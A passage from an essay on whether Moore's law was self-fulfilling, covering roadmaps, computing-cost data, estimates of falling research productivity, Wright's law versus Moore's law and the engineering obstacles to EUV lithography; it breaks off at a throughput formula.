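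Mead had done much to spread that belief. In 1967 Moore asked him how small transistors could get. Mead calculated that efficiency would grow as the cube of the reduction in size, which matches the fall in switching energy under Dennard scaling. He then toured companies, universities and the military with the latest version of Moore's chart, trying to convince people that smaller transistors would work better. The belief he spread rested on physics, so engineers who doubted it could check his calculation.

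David Brock's comparison with legislation emphasizes the agreement among firms. He argues that the roadmap turned Moore's law from a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy by setting out what the industry had to achieve and when. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a firm that missed a target lost customers but faced no legal penalty.

Mody's comparison with the laws of economics better explains why the people involved rarely felt they had agreed to anything. Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum that the heads of chip companies are locked into Moore's law because they believe their competitors and partners are too. They resemble shoppers who take a price as given even though their own purchases help to set it. Mody's description seems to fit the years before 1992 better, when there was no roadmap to agree on, and Brock's the years after.

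Mody also borrows a phrase from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called economics "an engine, not a camera" because its theories help to shape the markets they describe. MacKenzie's main example was a formula for pricing stock options, published in 1973. Prices matched it rather poorly at first, moved closer as traders began to use it, then moved away again after the crash of 1987. MacKenzie's account suits Moore's law better than the bank run does, because it does not require a theory to start out false. It also allows a theory to stop working while people are still using it.

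### Did the targets set the pace?

Misa (2019), in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, argues that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy that firms sustained by cooperating from 1975 to 2005. In this account, roadmaps gave companies the dimensions of future chips, so they all aimed at the same targets.

The roadmaps cannot explain the whole period, because the first appeared only in 1992. ITRS records that memory chips quadrupled their capacity every three years from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. For most of that time, firms could coordinate only through informal expectations, or perhaps they hardly needed to coordinate. Mark Kryder, the chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, suggested to Kelly that doubling every two years is what engineering companies do. In his account, a new product takes a year or two to design, test and bring to market, and almost any engineer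 can deliver a factor of two in that time, whereas a factor of five or ten is very hard. Kelly objects that engineers in many other fields fail to double anything, however long they work. The objection seems right, because although Kryder's account may explain why improvements arrive every two years, it does not explain why engineers could achieve a factor of two each time.

Some manufacturers also moved faster than the roadmap. A schedule in Kahng's slides has memory chips reaching a half-pitch of 100 nanometres in 2005, but ITRS reports that manufacturers had already reached 90 nanometres in 2004, more than a year ahead of that schedule. Competition would lead one to expect this, since a chipmaker that believes its rivals will meet the published date gains by getting there first. The roadmap seems to have worked more as a minimum than as a target, keeping slower firms on schedule while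 the leaders tried to beat it.

Publishing a date also did not ensure that the industry would meet it. The 2005 roadmap scheduled wafers 450 millimetres across for volume production in 2012. The editors admitted that the date came from an economic model and that they had chosen it partly to make the working groups study the change. No chipmaker adopted these wafers for volume production, and factories still use 300-millimetre ones. Equipment makers would have had to redesign most of the machines in a factory, and many doubted they would recover the cost. The dates for EUV slipped too, by more than a decade. A prediction fulfils itself only if people expect to profit from acting on it and can find a way to do what it requires.

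### Solar cells and batteries

Around 2009, Kelly objected in The Technium to the idea that belief was the source of Moore's law. Investors and customers would have welcomed solar cells that doubled in efficiency and halved in cost every two years. Solar cells are made of silicon, like chips, and solar cells and batteries depend on much the same chemistry. Yet in Kelly's charts both had improved only slowly for two decades. Kelly asked why, if belief could produce an exponential curve, it had not done so for solar cells and batteries.

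Prices since then have weakened the example. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in recent dollars, about $2 in 2010 and about 30 cents in the early 2020s. Lithium-ion battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and less than $150 by 2023. Both prices have halved roughly every four years since Kelly wrote, which is close to an exponential fall. Expectations may well have helped here too, because governments subsidised buyers, manufacturers built huge factories in the expectation that the market would grow, and the larger market helped to bring costs down.

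But the fall was only about half as fast as the classic rate for chips, and Kelly's battery chart showed energy density, which has risen far more slowly than prices have fallen. Physics explains much of the difference. A transistor half as wide still works as a switch, and usually switches faster. A solar cell with half the area collects half the light, and a battery with half the material stores half the energy. Manufacturers can make the materials cheaper and better, but they cannot keep halving the amount they use every two years. Kelly noticed that nearly all the exponential trends on his list came from technologies that people could improve by making something smaller.

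Kelly therefore has a good argument against the view that belief was the only cause, but few people hold that view. Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable and that it became a self-fulfilling prophecy, but also gives much of the credit to the fact that shrinking a transistor involved no trade-offs, which is rare. Firms could coordinate so well on chips because they all gained from the same step.

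### Computing before Moore

Kelly's other objection is that some of these trends began before anyone could have believed in them. Hard disks started improving exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), argues that technological progress accelerates. Its best-known evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy since 1900. The number rises through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Kurzweil estimates that computing power was already doubling every three years at the start of the twentieth century. If so, Moore's law continued a trend that no industry roadmap could have caused.

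The economist William Nordhaus collected a larger set of data in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computer, by how fast they performed standard tasks and what that cost. Before 1945 the cost fell by about 0.6% a year, too little to distinguish from no change. The decline then sped up sharply, most likely in 1944, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to electronic computers.

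This contradicts the early part of Kurzweil's curve. Doubling every three years from 1900 to 1940 would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 10,000. Nordhaus estimates that the move from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved computing capability perhaps tenfold. He considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of a machine's speed could differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size are still too small to explain the thousandfold difference between the two figures.

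The later part of the curve is much better supported. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of computing halved about every 22 months. This fall was under way twenty years before Moore's article and well before the first chip, so his forecast cannot have started it. The roadmap did not visibly speed it up either, since costs fell no faster after 1995 than in the decade before.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended this approach to 2022 by matching processor prices to scores on standard benchmarks. Both studies give their rates as logarithms, so the table converts them into ordinary percentages. The rows are only roughly comparable because Nordhaus priced whole machines rather than just processors.

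| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century | Nordhaus |
| 1945–1980 | 31% | 22 months | Nordhaus |
| After 1980 | 47% | 13 months | Nordhaus |
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 19 months | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | about 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |

The last figure exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015, possibly because demand for such processors had grown. Graphics processors, which many buyers now use instead for parallel work such as machine learning, still became about 17% cheaper a year for the same performance. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown in computing as a whole to the mid-2010s, but their regressions for ordinary processors show a clear slowdown from 2005 on three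 of the four benchmarks.

That earlier slowdown is the most useful evidence about what coordination can do. In 2005 the roadmap was at its height, with more than a thousand experts setting targets and companies still measuring themselves against them. Transistor counts kept rising, but Dennard scaling had ended, so smaller transistors no longer ran faster at the same power, and the cost of computing fell about half as fast as before. A shared schedule can explain why the pace was so regular, since it helped many separate firms get ready for each new generation at about the same time. But it doesn't explain why transistors could shrink at all, or why for thirty years the smaller ones were also faster and cheaper.

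## What the statistics show about effort and progress

Companies report what they spend on research, so economists can estimate how much work it took to keep transistors shrinking. The estimates suggest that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip needed more research than the one before. Production figures are harder to interpret because chips got cheaper over the same years that factories made more of them, so either the passage of time or the growth in production could be the cause.

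### Eighteen times the research

The best-known estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The four economists start from an identity:

**growth rate = research productivity × research effort**

Research effort is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, which converts dollars into a number of people. Research productivity is the growth rate per unit of effort, so growth equals effort times productivity by definition. Many theories of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant rate of exponential growth, and these definitions make that assumption testable. If it were true of chips, research productivity would have stayed constant, and the growth rate of transistor counts would have risen as the industry hired more researchers.

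For the growth rate, Bloom and colleagues simply took Moore's law as given. They assumed that transistor counts grew by 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. (This rate is continuously compounded, and is the same as 41% counted once a year.)

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, which also do research unrelated to chips, they counted only part of the spending, based on how many of each company's patents concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This converts all spending, including spending on laboratory equipment, into the number of researchers the same money would have hired.

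Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The amount of effort that produced growth of 35% a year in 1971 accounted for about 2 percentage points of annual growth in 2014.

The constant growth rate is a simplification, because transistor counts rose in jumps. This matters little, since if growth slowed over the period, research productivity fell even further. Missing data from the early years would matter more, because leaving out some of the research of the 1970s would make the rise in effort look bigger than it was. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

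The rise in effort is less dramatic per doubling. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. Bloom and colleagues use a number, β, to measure how quickly research gets harder as a technology improves. In their model, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology, here the transistor count. Effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. They estimate that β is more than 3 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields.

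By this measure, transistors were unusually easy to keep improving. Research productivity fell so fast because the industry went through so many doublings in a short time. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for these doublings because demand for better chips was growing so quickly.

These figures support the claim that a steady pace of progress requires growing effort. They count against Kevin Kelly's expectation that constant effort would be enough, and fit Burg and Ausubel's view that each advance took more investment than the last. They don't show whether the industry needed any particular company or person.

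### Whose research counts

The 18-fold figure depends on which spending goes into the total. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions:

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow: every firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
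| Broad: all research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The narrow version exists because chip companies now also do research on many other things. About 75% of Intel's patents concerned semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% did by 2010. The 347-fold rise for Intel alone is a poor guide to the industry's effort because it mostly reflects the growth of a start-up. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research.

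A post on the blog Nintil reran the calculation and questioned whether companies like Broadcom, which design chips but don't manufacture them, belong in the total. It then counted only the companies that fit more transistors into less space, namely the equipment suppliers and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips for other companies. Their research spending rose more than 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. Dividing that spending by American graduate wages, which nearly doubled over the period, gives a rise in effort of about 8-fold, the same as in the narrow estimate but in less than half the time.

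Some of this rise must come from TSMC's own growth, as with Intel, because TSMC was still a young company in 1995. Using American wages for researchers in Taiwan and the Netherlands is also odd. If wages there grew faster than American wages, effort rose by less than 8-fold. Even so, Nintil found no plausible choice of firms that would leave research productivity constant.

The most detailed criticism dates from 2021. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how four adjustments could make the whole increase disappear:

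1. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, as in the narrow estimate.
2. Semiconductor research now also covers solar cells, sensors and other devices. If only half of it still helps to make chips denser, the rise is 4-fold.
3. Suppose the most gifted engineers left for software, so that the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th. If this made each researcher a quarter as productive, the rise is gone.
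4. If the companies also became old and bureaucratic, and this doubled the work needed for each advance, chip research has actually become twice as easy.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise. They think it extremely unlikely that a constant number of researchers could have kept Moore's law going.

The first two adjustments are reasonable. The third is much weaker, because it relies on a study of mathematically gifted young Americans rather than data about who left the chip industry. In that study, people in the top 0.25% of ability were about six times as likely to later get a patent as people who barely made the top 1%. The fourth adjustment is largely compatible with the claim about effort. If an ageing company needs twice as many researchers for the same doubling, the doubling does take more effort, even though the cause is bureaucracy.

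Bloom and colleagues had expected wages to correct for talent, since weaker researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay hardly follows ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. This is a good argument against measuring talent by wages, but talent would have to have fallen enormously to cancel even an 8-fold rise. In their response to the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was no higher in 2005 than in 1975.

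### Doublings, ideas and patents

The economist Brad DeLong made a more basic objection in *Must-Read* (2017). An early draft by Bloom and colleagues had put the rise in the number of researchers at 25-fold. DeLong pointed out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first, and DeLong found it odd to be surprised that this took 25 times as many researchers.

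Guzey and colleagues quantify the same point. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The transistor counts fit both assumptions equally well.

Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit, and say they measure whether exponential growth is getting harder. This is the right way to test Moore's law, which is a claim about doublings, though it may be a poor way to measure human inventiveness. Guzey and colleagues agree that the choice of unit for ideas does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth.

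Transistor counts may also be too narrow a measure of what the research achieved. Kressel, of the investment firm Warburg Pincus, argues this in *The end of Moore's Law?* Companies now get much of their improvement from building chips in three dimensions and packaging logic and memory closer together. A broader measure would count that work, but it could make research productivity look worse, because the cost of computing has fallen more slowly since 2005.

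Two more recent studies dispute the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They found that the return on an extra dollar of research rose sharply, but concluded that innovations also became obsolete sooner, probably because rivals overtook them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research increased, but firms grew more slowly for a given rate of growth in their patents.

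In a 2025 discussion of an earlier version of the patent study, the magazine Asterisk reported that breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled after 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms.

That explanation does not apply well to chips, because density depends on what a factory can make, not on how many customers adopt the chips. But the distinction between ideas and growth is still useful. Engineers may find ideas as easily as before but need more of them for each doubling. If so, both sides are right, and a steady pace still takes growing effort.

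### Did the research cause the progress?

Research budgets grew because chip sales grew, and chip sales grew partly because chips improved. Nobody held research effort fixed to test its effect on progress, so the data don't meet Woodward's standard for an intervention.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of how economists estimate the returns to research, sets out the general formula:

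**growth rate = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ**

Here, I is the research input, θ is a constant and β is defined as before. The exponent λ measures how much faster a technology improves when more people work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at first. If λ is less than 1, some of the new researchers duplicate others' work.

When effort and transistor counts both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. For chips this ratio is about 5, because transistor counts grew about five times as fast as effort. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. The model fits the same history just as well if λ is 0.75, in which case β is about 0.15 and research productivity fell by 5.1% a year.

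In the extreme case, both exponents are zero, so extra research achieves nothing and chips improve at their own pace. The series cannot rule this out, but chipmakers and IBM's disk engineers did speed up when competition pushed them. It would also be strange for dozens of competing companies to keep raising their research budgets for nothing.

The series does rule out constant research productivity, since 18 times the effort, or even 8 times, did not make transistor counts grow any faster. The reason productivity fell is less clear. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that production technology keeps getting more expensive as chips shrink, that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and that these two effects are hard to separate. The difference matters for future progress because more money can overcome high costs but not a physical limit.

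### Factories and the firms that can afford them

Bloom and colleagues count research but not the cost of building factories, which has also grown, according to figures collected in *Slowing Moore's Law*. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries estimated $10 billion to $12 billion for a factory making "7 nanometre" chips and $14 billion to $18 billion for one making "5 nanometre" chips. After inflation, that is roughly a sixfold rise in two decades.

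People in the industry expected costs to rise faster than they did. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. If the cost of a factory had grown at that rate from 1998, it would have reached about $40 billion by 2017.

As with lithography machines, faster output helped make up for the higher price of factories. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the number of wafers a factory could process in an hour rose from 20 to between 40 and 50. But a company has to raise the money for a factory before selling any chips, and it needs enough customers to keep the factory busy. Designing chips has become expensive too. A semiconductor consultant estimated in 2012 that a complex "14 nanometre" chip would cost between $200 million and $500 million to design, which only makes sense for products that sell in very large numbers.

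The number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the "130 nanometre" node in the early 2000s and five at the "22 nanometre" node a decade later. Of the four that remained in 2016, GlobalFoundries gave up its "7 nanometre" process in 2018, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

The fall in the number of companies able to make a leading chip suggests that progress depends on institutions as well as money. When there were twenty, losing one would hardly have slowed the industry. With three, losing one could easily cause a delay, and the other two would face less competitive pressure. Potential replacements have become scarce, although the count does not show that any of the three is irreplaceable.

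### Time or experience

Products get cheaper through research, and also because manufacturers learn by making them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aircraft fell as the total number built went up. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Moore's law has a counterpart for costs, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines the two in this way and notes that they can both be true. As formulas they are:

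- **Moore's law:** cost = C₀ × e^(−m × t)
- **Wright's law:** cost = a × Q^(−w)

Here t is time, C₀ is the initial cost, m is the yearly rate of decline, Q is cumulative output and a is a constant. The exponent w determines how much the cost falls with experience. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%.

The two laws differ on whether lower prices depend on effort. If Moore's law describes the true cause, buyers only have to wait for prices to fall, whereas under Wright's law a product gets cheaper only if people make and buy more of it.

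Unfortunately, ordinary data can't tell them apart. Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed why in 1979:

1. Suppose output grows exponentially at a rate g. Cumulative output soon grows at the same rate, so Q = Q₀ × e^(g × t).
2. Put this into Wright's law. The cost becomes a × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−w × g × t).
3. The part before the exponential is just the cost at the start. So cost falls exponentially with time, exactly as in Moore's law, and m = w × g.

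If a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and output doubles every two years, then the Wright's law exponent w is 0.32 and the growth rate of output g is 0.35. The rate of cost decline, m = wg, is therefore 0.11, so the cost falls by about 11% a year. The same data fit Moore's law perfectly when cost is plotted against the date and Wright's law perfectly when it is plotted against cumulative output.

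The predictions differ only if output stops growing at its usual rate. Suppose the factories in this example keep production flat from now on. Cumulative output then takes about 3 years to double, another 6 to double again, and another 12 to double a third time. After ten years, Wright's law predicts that the product will be 38% cheaper, while Moore's law still predicts 67%.

Nagy and colleagues tested several such laws on the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They concluded that Wright's law gave the best forecasts "but Moore's law is not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). They also found that production tended to grow exponentially, which is the condition under which Sahal's argument holds.

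*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison with a different statistical method and again found that Wright's law predicted only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. This result doesn't support either waiting for a technology to improve or buying more of it to speed up progress, since the two laws would forecast almost equally well whichever one described the real cause.

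### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecast based on a cost trend is likely to miss. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock. Each change starts from the previous year's cost, so the shocks add up over time.

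The model gives a formula for the error:

**average squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

In this formula τ is the number of years ahead, and m now stands for the number of past yearly changes that went into the trend. The error is on a logarithmic scale, in units of the technology's typical yearly shock. The term τ comes from the shocks that add up after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, and it grows faster. With five yearly changes to go on, the two are equal at five years ahead, and at twenty years the second is four times as large. (The fraction in front is close to 1 unless m is small.)

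To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks added up faster. Once they corrected for this, the model fitted well, although beyond about 11 years progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

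The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years in the data. If that trend continued for another ten years, the cost would fall about 150-fold. With the correction, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the fall will be between about 50-fold and 470-fold. This range is much wider than for most chemicals, because fast-improving technologies generally had larger shocks too.

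Farmer and Lafond made these forecasts without any information about researchers, budgets or companies, but progress may still depend on all three. Where research and production grew along with progress, as they did for chips, the trend already includes the usual growth in effort. The test doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

The results also depend on which technologies were included. Farmer and Lafond left out 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their formula describes how far an improving technology may deviate from its trend, but it can't be used to predict which technologies will improve.

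### Evidence from the war and from memory chips

To separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, economists need a case where output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Normally, a product that gets cheaper sells more, which raises cumulative output even if experience did nothing to lower the cost.

During the Second World War, the US military ordered the aircraft, ships and weapons it needed, whatever they cost. Orders rose and fell abruptly, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses records of this production to estimate separately how much costs fell because of experience and how much because of a trend over time. It attributes the fall about equally to each.

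This study is the best evidence that making more of a product lowers its cost, though experience accounts for only half of the fall in cost. The half attributed to time also involves effort, because "time" here covers everything apart from a product's own cumulative output, including research and better management. The study supports the claim that progress takes some effort, but it does not show whether a steady pace needs ever more of it.

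*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) provides the closest evidence for chips. It covers seven generations of memory chips, firm by firm, from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another firm made, but it learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest. Losing one producer would therefore have left the others with less experience to learn from, but much of what that producer knew was specific to it, and the others could build up their own experience.

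Irwin and Klenow found that experience with the previous generation helped in only two of the seven generations, so each new chip largely had its own learning curve.

That makes experience a poor explanation for the long-run fall in memory prices. In Farmer and Lafond's data, memory got about 36% cheaper each year for 37 years. If each doubling of cumulative output cut the price by 20%, output would have had to double twice a year, growing about 10²²-fold over the 37 years. New generations of chips explain the fall much more easily. While chip capacity was quadrupling every three years, a constant price per chip would by itself have made each bit 37% cheaper every year.

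## Why extreme ultraviolet light was hard to use

A shorter wavelength prints finer lines, but engineers could reuse little of their DUV equipment at 13.5 nanometres. Even air absorbs EUV light, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024), so the mirrors that replace the lenses have to work in a vacuum. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light that hits it. The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and for most of the 2010s nobody had one powerful enough.

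### Mirrors built from thin layers

A polished metal surface reflects almost no EUV light that hits it straight on. A boundary between molybdenum and silicon does little better, returning well under 1%. Engineers get a useful mirror by stacking dozens of these boundaries so that the weak reflections add up:

1. They coat a very smooth base with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. At each boundary a little light turns back and the rest goes deeper.
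2. They make each pair of layers about 6.9 nanometres thick. Light that turns back one pair further down covers that distance twice, so it returns 13.8 nanometres behind. That is one full wavelength, because the wavelength is slightly longer inside the layers than in a vacuum.
3. Waves that are one full wavelength apart rise and fall together and so reinforce each other. With 40 to 50 pairs, about 70% of the light comes back.

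*A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives this reflectivity as the reason the industry settled on 13.5 nanometres. More pairs would hardly help, because both materials absorb some light and little of it gets past the fiftieth pair. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* puts the theoretical maximum reflectivity at about 70%.

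Reaching that maximum required improving the boundaries between the layers, because molybdenum and silicon react where they touch, which blurs the boundary and weakens the reflection. In *Improved Reflectance and Stability of Mo/Si Multilayers*, Bajt, Alameda and colleagues (2001) at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California separated the layers with films of boron carbide less than half a nanometre thick. This raised the reflectance to 70% with 50 pairs of layers, compared with at most 68.8% for ordinary coatings with 60 pairs.

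Small gains like this matter because the losses multiply. In an EUV machine, the light reflects off four mirrors that shape the beam, then off the mask, which is itself a mirror, and then off six more mirrors that shrink the image onto the wafer. If each of these eleven surfaces reflects 70% of the light, about 2% reaches the wafer (0.7 to the 11th power). At 65%, less than 1% would.

Using fewer mirrors would save a lot of light. Es'kin and colleagues cite a proposal with only four mirror reflections, which would pass 18% of the light even if each mirror reflected only 65%. But designers use six projection mirrors to keep the image sharp across the whole exposure field. Es'kin and colleagues have tested their own two-mirror design only in simulation.

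The base under the layers has to be extremely smooth. Bajt and colleagues reported that every extra 0.1 nanometres of fine roughness lowers reflectivity by about 2 percentage points. The German optics company ZEISS, which makes ASML's mirrors, says that if a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. On a mirror half a metre across, that bump would be about 0.06 nanometres high, less than the width of an atom. Each mirror takes months to make.

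ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) dates the company's EUV work to a workshop in 1995, when people in the field thought the technology was unfeasible. More than 1,200 European partners eventually contributed to the work. The unit that shapes the beam before it reaches the mask has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tonnes.

Reflectivity delayed EUV only briefly, however. Laboratory coatings in 2001 already reflected as much light as commercial machines would need, and today's mirrors still reflect about 70%. This is close to the physical limit, so engineers could get more light to the wafer mainly by producing more of it.

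### Light from tin droplets

No lamp or laser directly produces enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML's machines get it from a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) compared materials for making the plasma at Cymer, an American maker of light sources that ASML soon bought. When heated by a carbon dioxide laser, tin turned 4% to 5% of the laser's energy into usable light, compared with at most 1% for xenon and 1.5% for lithium. Indium did about as well as tin and melts more easily, but its light peaks at 14.5 nanometres, which the machines' mirrors do not reflect.

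These tests used flat, solid targets. In a production source, a slab of tin would spray far too much debris, so engineers use droplets instead. The following happens about 50,000 times a second:

1. A nozzle shoots out a jet of molten tin, which breaks into tiny drops that merge into droplets about 30 micrometres wide. They fly 1.5 millimetres apart at about 75 metres a second.
2. A first laser pulse, the pre-pulse, flattens the droplet into a disc. Without it most of the main pulse would miss, because the laser's focus is about 100 micrometres wide and a round droplet covers only 9% of that area.
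3. The main pulse turns the disc into plasma, which sends out EUV light in all directions.
4. A curved mirror called the collector gathers part of this light and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of the machine. The source power is the number of watts that pass through this opening.

*Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (2018) explains that the shape of the disc is very sensitive to where the pre-pulse hits the droplet, and that a tilted disc can reflect laser light back into the laser and destabilise it.

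*Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how the pre-pulse greatly improved efficiency. The first sources that customers received, from late 2010, hit each droplet once and converted about 0.8% of the laser energy into usable light. With a pre-pulse and a better laser, efficiency reached 2.5% by 2013, and it passed 5% after the team learned to shape the pulses and spread the tin more thinly. But a source still needed more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to deliver 200 watts, because the plasma turned only 5% of that power, about 1,000 watts, into usable light, and most of this light did not pass through the opening.

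The exploding tin also coats the collector. In 2011 a collector lost 10% of its reflectivity after 2 billion pulses, or 11 hours at 50,000 pulses a second. Engineers fill the chamber with thin hydrogen gas, which slows the tin ions before they can damage the collector. The plasma splits some of the hydrogen into single atoms, which react with tin on the collector to form a gas that pumps can remove. But the hydrogen also absorbs up to 20% to 30% of the EUV light, and some of the tin gas breaks down on the collector and leaves tin there again.

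By 2017 collectors had lasted for more than 100 billion pulses, about 23 days of continuous firing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, written around 2016, reports that chipmakers had to replace the collector every three months and wanted it to last a year.

### Masks and resists

The mask has its own stack of 40 layer pairs, capped with ruthenium, according to *The refined EUV mask model* (2019). The circuit pattern sits on top of the stack in a material that absorbs the light. A speck under the layers can ruin the mask even if the surface pattern is perfect. If the speck lifts the stack by 3.4 nanometres, light reflected from that spot travels 6.8 nanometres less than the light around it. This is half a wavelength, so the two partly cancel, and the machine prints the same flaw at every exposure. Mask makers have to find bumps a few nanometres high on a plate 15 centimetres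 across. VerWey lists separate specialist suppliers for making, inspecting, cleaning and repairing masks.

Dust can also land on a finished mask. DUV masks have a transparent film, the pellicle, stretched a few millimetres above the pattern, and dust that lands on it is too far out of focus to print. An EUV pellicle has to be extremely thin because almost every material absorbs EUV light. The light crosses the film twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a film that lets through 90% on each pass blocks 19% of the light overall. The film also has to survive the heat from the light it absorbs.

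The resist on the wafer should record a sharp image, need little light and leave smooth edges, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. In the most common type of resist, each photon releases acid that sets off many further reactions, so little light is needed. But the acid also drifts sideways and blurs the pattern. Chemists can restrict the drift, but then the resist needs more light.

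Roughness comes partly from chance. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. At a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, a patch of resist 5 nanometres square receives about 340 photons. Because photons arrive at random, that number typically varies by about its square root, which is 18, or 5%. The number absorbed varies by a larger percentage, since many photons pass straight through the resist. Quadrupling the dose would halve the percentage variation, but the exposure would take four times as long.

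The source power needed therefore depended on the resist. Lammers's *EUV Remains Elusive* reported that in mid-2012 Intel's lithography director, Yan Borodovsky, argued that printing the small holes for electrical contacts would need doses of 60 to 70 millijoules and a source of more than 1,000 watts. ASML was aiming for 250 watts.

### From watts to the cost of a wafer

The link between power and throughput is simple:

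**time per wafer = dose × wafer area / power at the wafer + handling time**

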